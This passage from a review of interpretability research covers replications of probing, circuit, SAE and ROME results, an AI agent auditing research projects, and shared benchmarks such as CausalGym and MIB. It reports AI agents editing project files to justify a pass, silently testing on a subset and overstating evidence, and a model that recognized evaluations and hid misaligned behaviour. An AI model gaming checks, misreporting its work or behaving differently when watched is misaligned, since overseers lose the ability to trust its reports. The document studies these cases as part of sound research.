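Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but a program that uses a correct explanation should need less computation. Over 100 networks, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on the new explanation took 0.75. That program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on the coset explanation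 guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They caution that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever writes the program may write one that guarantees less than it could.

Wu and colleagues got their most troubling result by repeating the interventions that had convinced Stander and colleagues. They used a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so a false account would have passed the same test.

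Both rival accounts came from outside the original team, and no one disputed the networks' accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since proposed that networks trained on a related task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, use approximate cosets. It presents this as a way to unify earlier explanations of that task and connect them with the work on permutations.

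### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the latents were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

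This undermines the idea that an SAE's dictionary lists the features a model really uses, but not the reconstruction scores, since two different dictionaries can rebuild an activation equally well. Paulo and Belrose, who train SAEs themselves, recommend treating the dictionary as one useful way to break activations down. Separately, Chanin's audit of SAEBench found that some test scores change noticeably with the seed even when the SAE stays the same.

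### A mismatch in ROME's code

Researchers who used ROME found that a single edit could sometimes ruin a model's ability to predict ordinary text. In 2024, separate teams led by Akshat Gupta and Wanli Yang each traced the problem to the published code.

ROME's formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code used it in some places, but in others it used the key from the edit prompt alone, here called $k_0$. The change to the weights was therefore

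$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_0}$$

If $k_0$ is close to $k_*$, the substitution makes little difference. But when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, there is no earlier text for attention to use, and $k_0$ can be very different from the average. The denominator may then be close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. Using the same kind of key throughout fixes this.

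*KnowledgeDebugger* checked the diagnosis in 2026 with three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Normal |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | One token, in the middle | Normal |
| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | One token, at the start | Collapse |

The third edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the weight change were both off by a factor of about a thousand. With the corrected code, the same edit left every measure in its normal range. This supports the diagnosis, but one edit isn't enough to show that the fix always works.

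The fault doesn't invalidate ROME's formula or show that its published averages were wrong, since a few disastrous edits may barely change an average over thousands. Yang's later work on QAEdit challenged editing scores more directly, because the success rates themselves fell under ordinary test conditions.

### Thirty projects checked by an AI agent

These reruns all began with a particular result. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, instead checked a collection of projects in February 2026. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, but humans had written only ten of them:

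- In ten projects, an AI agent had tried to repeat a known result, such as the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.
- In another ten, an AI agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.
- The remaining ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their work, including the one for ROME.

More than 90% of the 30 research outputs had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents produced two thirds of them and the human third wasn't a random sample, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often published interpretability research fails. Some of the failures were also minor. One checklist item was whether code repeated itself, and human evaluators agreed with MechEvalAgent about that only 30–40% of the time. An item also counted as failed if MechEvalAgent failed it in any of three runs.

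The human repositories passed 78.9% of individual items and the AI-written projects passed about 75%. They differed more on whether the main results came with error bars or statistical tests, which was true of six of the ten human repositories and none of the AI projects.

A few failures were serious. An AI agent repeating a study of how models complete acronyms tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples, without saying so, and reported a correlation of 0.66 with the full model. The correlation on the whole dataset was 0.72. In the project on indirect objects, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was recalling the published conclusion. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook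 file that wouldn't open.

Three authors filled in the same checklists by hand, with one author checking each project. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others. It also needed supervision, since in early runs it sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce 16 papers. They scored how reliably the agents ran experiments, so their results don't show how many of the papers' findings replicated.

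### Comparing the three records

| Case | Kind of rerun | Who did it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of BERT neurons | New data | The original researchers | Interpretation |
| CCS | New prompts and models, and a new reading | Outsiders | Interpretation |
| Group multiplication | Newly trained networks and a new reading | Outsiders | Interpretation, and some of the evidence for it |
| SAE features | New seeds | Researchers who train SAEs | Interpretation |
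| ROME's collapsing edits | Same code on new edits, then corrected code | Outsiders | Code |

These five cases don't show that editing research is more reliable or that its code is worse. They are well known because their results changed, and a rerun that confirms a result is less likely to become a paper. Nobody has rerun a representative sample from any of the three fields.

The kind of failure also depends on the kind of claim. Researchers can be wrong about what a neuron means or which algorithm a network uses even if all their numbers are right. A claim that an edit works is mostly about the model's output, where a collapse is easy to see once somebody looks. Editing researchers also took ROME's high scores as evidence of where a model stores facts. The scores held up, but that interpretation failed, as interpretations had in probing and mechanistic interpretability.

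## Why the measures stayed apart

The three groups share some researchers, and since 2023 they have also shared panels and workshops, yet each group has kept its own scores. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Conferences and their reviewers reward progress on scores they already know.
- Software packages come with one way of calculating a score, and people use what the package offers.
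- Nobody has a list of right answers about a model's internals, so each group measures whatever its own method can produce.
- The groups ask different questions and need different measures, so nothing has gone wrong.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and people may still use a measure for reasons other than the one it began with. No study seems to compare the three groups directly, so the evidence comes from research on machine learning in general and from the history of each measure.

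### Reviewers and familiar scores

Sociologists have studied how machine learning researchers settle on shared tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers working on the same task, such as recognizing faces, rely on the same few datasets. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

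$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If papers use one dataset 28 times and three others 4 times each, the coefficient is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020.

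After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in NLP, where its direction depended on the statistical model. Dataset use in NLP is still very uneven, though. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that, among NLP datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

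Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that reviewers contribute to this by often complaining that a paper didn't test its method on some well-known dataset, which teaches researchers to make safe choices. The paper doesn't count such complaints, but it reports that all the highly cited papers it checked on improving pretrained language models used GLUE, a popular set of language tests. That suggests GLUE was close to compulsory, but it doesn't show whether reviewers were the reason.

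The choice of test can decide which method wins. Dehghani and colleagues compared the scores of about 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. The 70 sets produced six different winners. In model editing, MEMIT came first, third or last in one comparison, depending on how Pohl and colleagues scored the edits. A group whose methods do well on its own test therefore has a reason to keep that test, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

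Reviewers' demand for familiar scores explains editing better than the other two fields. A new editing paper usually compares its method with many older ones, which it can't do without the standard scores. But reviewers are unlikely to have made mechanistic researchers adopt faithfulness, because most mechanistic work still appeared on blogs and forums when Wang and colleagues set out their criteria for circuits in 2022. In probing, researchers proposed control tasks, mutual information, description length and Pareto curves within about two years. We wouldn't expect that if they could publish only with a familiar score.

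*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI benchmarking with "organic" evaluation, in which peer review and citation gradually produce a consensus. Model editing is closer to benchmarking, while probing and circuit research are closer to organic evaluation, so the pressure to beat a standard score should be strongest in editing.

The argument from concentration also fails to explain why different groups use different tests, though it explains why people within a group use the same one. Koch and colleagues found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for some other task. Editing researchers did this too when they took zsRE from question answering. Borrowing another group's data is evidently easy, so there must be another reason why the groups still score success differently.

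### What explainability papers claim

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) studied the wider field of explainable AI, which includes SAEs, mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution (estimating how much each part of an input influenced the output). They searched abstracts from six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for words such as "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that weren't mainly about explaining models, which left 617. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. As a check, they repeated the analysis with 108 papers from ACL 2025.

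| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (%) | ACL 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77 | 66 |
| Experiments on the faithfulness of explanations | 56 | 55 |
| A new evaluation metric | 17 | 20 |
| A formal definition of what explaining a model means | 11 | 4 |
| A user study | 11 | 20 |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have been developing methods before deciding what the methods are for or how to judge them. If so, that would help explain why groups drift towards convenient scores, since a researcher who hasn't defined the goal can't use it to choose a measure. The 77% would also make sense if reviewers prefer new methods. But the sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers treated other kinds of work worse.

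The numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even a 12% error rate is a serious problem for the 11% figures, which a modest number of wrong answers could double or halve, but it matters less for the 77% figure.

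Half of the 617 papers also claimed to be mainly about models designed to be interpretable from the start, whereas probing, circuit research and editing are usually applied to models not designed that way. The study doesn't separate these three groups, and it counts every kind of faithfulness experiment the same way, so two papers could both get a "yes" for faithfulness even if one tested a circuit by ablation and the other deleted words from the input. The similar figures of 56% and 55% therefore don't show that the conferences agree on a measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that they mainly criticize methods meant to help people who use or build models, not research on model internals for scientific understanding.

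### Default settings in software

The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used explanation methods. They could give several reasons for choosing a particular method. Eighteen said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular and 10 that rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation.

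Convenience clearly matters to these people, but they were explaining why they chose a method, not why they chose a score. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability, while 24 had used feature attribution. The researchers acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may also have been more likely to answer.

The evidence is more direct in editing, where Jeong and colleagues took both their scoring and several competing editing methods from EasyEdit. Habit and ready-made code are also more plausible reasons than speed for keeping teacher forcing. But De Cao and colleagues and Meng and colleagues used versions of the three editing scores before EasyEdit existed, so the toolkit could have spread the scores but did not introduce them.

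Shared software hasn't led circuit researchers to use the same calculation. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven studies ablated a model in the same way, and Mahale tried thousands of combinations of options, all from published software. A package can even bring one group's measure into another group's work, as SAEBench did by including sparse probing.

### Scores that come with the method

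Each group could easily get its original score from its own method, without needing a reviewer or a toolkit. Training a probe produces an accuracy. Ablating part of a model changes its output, and faithfulness compares that output with the full model's. An SAE's two basic scores correspond to the two terms of its training loss. An editing method is supposed to change an answer, so its developer checks whether it changed.

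If a lack of ground truth keeps the measures different, they should become more alike when researchers supply it, and there are signs that they do. Researchers have tested circuit searches on networks compiled from known programs, SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and unlearning methods on models that learned facts in known weights. In each case they could measure how much of the known answer the method had found, instead of relying only on the method's usual score. But these are a few experiments designed for this purpose, so they may not show what a whole field would do.

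Missing ground truth can't be the only reason the measures stayed apart. Miller and colleagues knew the whole program behind one of their networks, but the correct circuit still depended on what they counted as part of the task. Editing researchers can look up the correct output for any edit, yet they calculate efficacy in several incompatible ways. Vague targets are also common in ordinary AI benchmarks, which normally come with an answer key. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

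Dehghani and colleagues use recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, as an example of what can happen in a field without a standard test. Papers in that field prepare the same datasets differently and use different metrics, and in one case changing the metric reversed the ranking of the methods. Researchers may then unknowingly settle on a set-up that favors their method. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake, because there are many ways to ablate a circuit.

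### Gamed, or wrong from the start?

Goodhart's law may not fully explain why the measures stayed apart. People usually take it to mean that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's original observation from 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

A regularity can collapse only if it existed. If a score never followed the quantity of interest, it was always a poor measure, and optimization didn't spoil it. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the score followed the quantity when nobody was trying to raise the score.

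Probing accuracy was a poor measure of learned grammar even before anyone competed on it, because probes did almost as well on Zhang and Bowman's untrained network as on trained ones. Teacher forcing has a similar fault, since a failed edit can get most of its marks from the words that the test supplies. Neither fault is an example of Goodhart's law, because neither came from people optimizing for the measure.

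Optimizing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for reconstruction and sparsity improved them up to a point, but it can also reward absorption, as when an SAE learns "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal". Training can produce this shortcut without anyone trying to cheat.

A milder version of the law applies whenever a researcher chooses the best of many candidates. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height is related to ability, but the tallest candidates won't usually be the best players. In general, suppose that

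$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the score, $G$ is the quality we care about and $\xi$ is the error. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, a circuit that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The rest is luck. Choosing the highest score still helps, but by less than the score suggests.

Pushing a measure higher may not help the goal at all if the errors, meaning the gaps between measure and goal, are occasionally enormous, because the highest scores will then come mostly from errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common these extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

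Researchers can respond to a useful score that optimization has spoiled by optimizing it less or keeping a separate test that nobody trains on, but they need a different score if the original never measured the target. Competition for publication can't explain all of the faults, since some of the worst appeared before there was much competition.

### Do different questions excuse different measures?

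A company that wants its chatbot to give a new answer needs a different test from a scientist who wants to know how the model produced the old one. De Cao and colleagues, for example, were mainly trying to correct a model's answers, so they could judge an editor by the answers the model gave after editing. Using different scores becomes a problem when researchers draw conclusions from them about something the scores don't measure.

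Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to check for this, based on work on the validity of psychological tests. They argue that a score supports a substantial conclusion only together with further assumptions:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is the set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. The wider the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. The paper is about predictive models, but its first three kinds of inference carry over to the Space Needle:

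| Inference | From a probe's accuracy | From an edit's success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The probe would do as well on other landmarks like those tested | The editor would do as well on other facts like those tested |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well with other datasets and prompts | The edits would also work in ordinary use |
| Conceptualization | The model represents the landmark's city | The editor changed the place where the model had stored the city |

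Each row needs evidence that the row above doesn't provide. In editing, Yang and colleagues found that success on tests often didn't carry over to ordinary use, and Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit wasn't good evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

A benchmark can rank models fairly well even when it poorly predicts their exact error rates on other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a famous test of image classification. When other researchers rebuilt its test set, models did 11–14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness, by contrast, often put pairs of circuits in the wrong order, especially with zero ablation.

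In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) distinguish tasks that match a real use from tasks that stand in for a more general capability. A test of a real use needs realistic data. A test of a capability also needs evidence that success depends on that capability, and researchers have to be able to define the capability without referring to the test. Editing scores were first used to measure success at a real use. Anyone who treats them as evidence about storage, as Meng and colleagues did, also has to show that a successful edit depends on finding the stored fact.

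So the groups' different questions justify many of the differences between their measures, but not every conclusion researchers have drawn from the scores. Those questions also can't explain why researchers who ask the same question calculate the answer differently, as editing researchers do for efficacy and circuit researchers do for faithfulness.

### What a direct study would need

The evidence best supports the view that researchers first adopted the measures each method made convenient, because they had no known answers about a model's internals to check against. Software and the need to compare new results with old ones probably helped keep the editing scores in use. The case that pressure from reviewers played a part is weaker, because it rests mostly on argument and on studies of other fields.

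Two pairs of explanations are especially hard to separate. The first is reviewers and software, since both would lead people to repeat a familiar calculation. The second is a group's method and its question, since the method may determine the question as well as the score. Someone who knows how to train probes, for example, is likely to ask what information a probe can extract.

A direct study would take a sample of papers and posts from each of the three literatures, year by year, including the forums and BlackboxNLP. For each one it would record the main conclusion, the score offered as evidence, the exact calculation and the software. It would also count how often each group cites the others for a way of measuring something, and not just for a finding, which Mosbach and colleagues' citation data can't show. The explanations make different predictions:

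| Explanation | What the study should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Mechanistic researchers' scores moved towards those of other conference papers after 2023, and reviews ask for particular scores |
| Software | People who adopt a package change how they calculate a score, while others working on the same problem don't |
| Missing ground truth | Papers on networks with known mechanisms use similar scores, whichever group wrote them |
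| Different questions | Researchers who draw the same kind of conclusion use the same kind of test, whichever group they belong to |

Papers by researchers who work in several of these groups would be especially useful evidence. Belinkov, for example, has published on probing, interventions and editing. One could check whether the measures in such a researcher's papers change with the question being studied or with the community the paper is written for.

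A language model could do much of the sorting, but the researchers would have to check far more than 25 of its answers. If they checked 400 answers to a single question and agreed with 88% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

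## Attempts at a shared measure

Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks that score methods from different communities on one scale. Most turn every method into an intervention. To score a probe, for example, researchers change activations along the direction the probe relies on and check whether the model's output changes, instead of counting the probe's accuracy. This makes the methods comparable, but it also means they are all judged by the kind of test that mechanistic interpretability researchers already used.

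### Probes in a causal contest

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven methods on the same 29 grammatical tasks and the same nine Pythia models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one task, a model is given either "The author near the senators", which it should continue with "is", or "The authors near the senators", which it should continue with "are". Each method must find a single direction in the activations that carries the difference. The researchers test every method with the same form of intervention. They run the model on the first phrase, replace the activation's value along that direction with the value from the second phrase, and measure how far the output moves from "is" to "are".

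If $p$ is a probability before the intervention and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the score is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

An intervention that does nothing scores 0. One that turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.2 and 0.8 scores log 16, or about 2.8.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effects. Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had argued about directions trained with this method. DAS intervenes on the model and adjusts a direction until the desired output becomes likely, so it trains on nearly the same thing that the benchmark measures. Probes are trained without the model's output. To account for this difference, Arora and colleagues adapted the control task that Hewitt and Liang had invented for probes. They replaced the two right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and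 "give", retrained each method, and subtracted its effect on this task from its original effect.

| Pythia model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the causal benchmark CausalGym, distributed alignment search (DAS) ranks above the probe, but a selectivity check taken from probing reverses that order in models with 160 million or more weights. DAS even found an effect in an untrained model. CausalGym does not include sparse autoencoders, circuit searches or model editors.

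Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, did something similar with facts, using Llama 2 7B and five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. A method has to find a feature for one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, that is separate from the entity's other attributes. When the feature's value for Tokyo replaces its value for Paris, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of answers that change when they should, the Iso score is the share that stay the same when they should, and the final score is the average of the two.

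Cause and Iso closely resemble efficacy and specificity in model editing, although the change they measure lasts for only one run. Taking their ordinary average has the same weakness as in editing, because a feature with no effect gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, which averages to 0.5. A harmonic mean would give it 0.

Huang and colleagues compared one kind of probe, a method that selects neurons, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and distributed alignment search (DAS). A new version of DAS that they had trained on both goals at once performed best. They did not include methods that edit weights.

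### MIB's circuit track

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the broadest of these benchmarks, with one track for circuits and another for causal variables. Belinkov is among the authors, as are Wiegreffe and David Bau, who worked on ROME. MIB uses four tasks:

- the indirect object task (IOI);
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt contains the answer;
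- ARC, a set of school science questions.

The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has fixed counterfactual prompts, and an intervention replaces the original activations with activations from these prompts. This settles several of the choices that Miller and colleagues had found affect a circuit's score. Anyone can submit a method to a public leaderboard, which scores it on a private test set.

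According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted every component that matters, including those that make the model do worse, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. MIB has a metric for each. With $F$ as the logit difference, $M$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

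$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two metrics are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

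The two goals lead to different circuits. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, one version of the gradient-based method EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits move the output towards the right answer about three times as far as the full model does. Such circuits would have a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores can't come from the same set of circuits.

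Because CMD averages over circuit sizes, researchers can't improve a method's score by picking a convenient threshold, but the average gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance below 3% of the edges and matched it perfectly above that would still have an excellent CMD of 0.03. In the graph of GPT-2 small that Conmy and colleagues used, 3% is about 1,000 edges, far more than a person could interpret one by one.

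Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods either estimate the importance of edges from gradients or learn which edges to keep. They also tested methods on a network with a known IOI circuit, scoring each method by the probability that it ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The next table gives some of these results and one submission to a later competition.

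| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, multiple choice in Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Improved edge selection (2025) | 0.02 | 0.45 | – |

Of the four baselines, searching with average activations has by far the worst CMD on GPT-2 small, but it recovers the known circuit better than two of the others. Part of its poor CMD arises because MIB always scores circuits with counterfactual activations, even when the search used another kind. The two results also come from different networks. Still, someone choosing a method by its CMD on GPT-2 small would have had no reason to prefer the one that best recovered the known circuit.

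### A competition on the same benchmark

BlackboxNLP, a workshop that grew out of NLP interpretability, ran this competition in mechanistic methods as its 2025 shared task. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods and achieved the best CPR on most of the tasks it entered. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next, and did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" because the best method depends on the metric.

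They also write that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, which overstates the results. The second team's method had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP had 0.09. A third team's method, which scores whole paths through the model, had 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen 2.5, where the best baseline had 0.01. The best baselines on GPT-2 small were already at 0.03, which left hardly any room for improvement.

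### MIB's causal-variable track

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular intermediate value, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers, or the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The method supplies a location in the model and a way of translating activations there into features. The benchmark then copies the chosen features from one run into another. The score is the share of examples where the output changes as it should if those features carried the value. The track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

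These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last two methods come from the only team that entered this track of the competition.

| Features | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected SAE latents | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected neurons | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| DAS | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 70 | – | 53 |
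| DAS with a small neural network | 70 | 81 | – |

SAE latents did slightly worse than ordinary neurons, an awkward result for a method meant to find better units than neurons. DAS did better than both, but, as in CausalGym, it trains on interventions like those in the test, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without any information about the test.

Averaging over layers can also change which method scores higher. When the value was the answer itself in Gemma 2 2B, copying the whole activation scored 61% on average and DAS scored 95%. At the best layer for each, copying the whole activation scored 100% and DAS 97%. DAS is therefore better at finding the value throughout the model, but in this case it has no advantage for someone who needs only one good place to intervene.

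The two new methods improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points on RAVEL in Llama 3.1. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough translation can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. They compare this with probes that memorize their training data and ask for more controls. The simple non-linear function did about as well as the small neural network, so the network's extra flexibility brought little benefit, but either could still be finding features the model doesn't have.

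MIB covers mechanistic interpretability well. Its results include neither ordinary probes, scored on what they can read, nor methods that edit weights.

### Steering and the cost to coherence

Another way to compare methods is by how well they control what a model writes. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept and rates the resulting text. Prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods, and even simple baselines beat SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the last result, reporting that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on Gemma 2 9B, using AxBench's ratings and labels from Stack Exchange forums. Both findings could be right, since SAEs may beat simple baselines in one set-up and still lose in most others. AxBench tests steering, so it doesn't measure whether a method has found a circuit or changed a fact.

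Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, put probes, SAEs and two kinds of lens in one framework. The logit lens translates an activation into scores for possible next tokens, and the tuned lens adds a learned adjustment. Each method can turn an activation $x$ into a list of features $z$, so the researchers gave each of them a way back as well:

1. Translate the activation into features.
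2. Raise the feature for a topic, such as yoga or coffee, until it is the strongest.
3. Translate the features back into an activation.
4. Let the model continue from there for 30 tokens.

(Probes don't need the translation. The researchers simply added the probe's direction to the activation.)

They tried this on four models with ten topics and 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's word appeared in the text. Since any method can force a word into the output by making a large enough change, they also had a language model rate how coherent the text was. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

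Of the interpretability methods, the lenses did best. They succeeded in about 50–60% of cases while keeping the text nearly as coherent as the model's normal output. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods. The probes steered poorly, even though they had separated sentences about each topic from other sentences with 100% accuracy, including on new examples. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned accidental differences between the two sets of sentences. Bad labels hurt the SAEs' results. For example, one latent with a label about coffee sometimes responded to beans instead.

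The test suits the lenses because each of their features is a token and success means that a particular word appears. Bhalla and colleagues chose such topics partly because every method could represent them. When they tried to make the model write in French, they couldn't use the logit lens. Prompting was generally best on the tasks involving French, religious language and gendered language, and no interpretability method was reliable across models and topics.

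The probe result is better supported than the ranking. Perfect decodability coincided with weak control in the same models and on the same topics. The comparison doesn't include circuit searches or weight edits.

### Judging methods by their use

If a sentence in the prompt works better than methods built for understanding, one response is to make usefulness the standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research by whether its findings guide decisions outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have tested that action. Their checklist includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning, and leaving the model's other abilities intact. Even at a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as insufficiently actionable.

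Orgad and colleagues don't want to exclude exploratory work. One of their examples is a 2021 paper that described MLPs as a kind of key-value memory. It recommended no specific action but later helped inspire model editing.

They also argue that a working application is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not a quirk of the analysis. It is good evidence only if a wrong finding would have been less useful. Model editing, which they list among the successes, is a poor example because ROME's edits worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so the edits would have worked whether or not the account of storage behind them was right.

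Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team took a similar position in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and regretted measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity. They couldn't tell from a lower reconstruction error what an SAE could be used for, but they soon found out by trying SAEs on concrete tasks. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that bears on a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

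The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than simple steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the same case to argue for testing methods against concrete goals.

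In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

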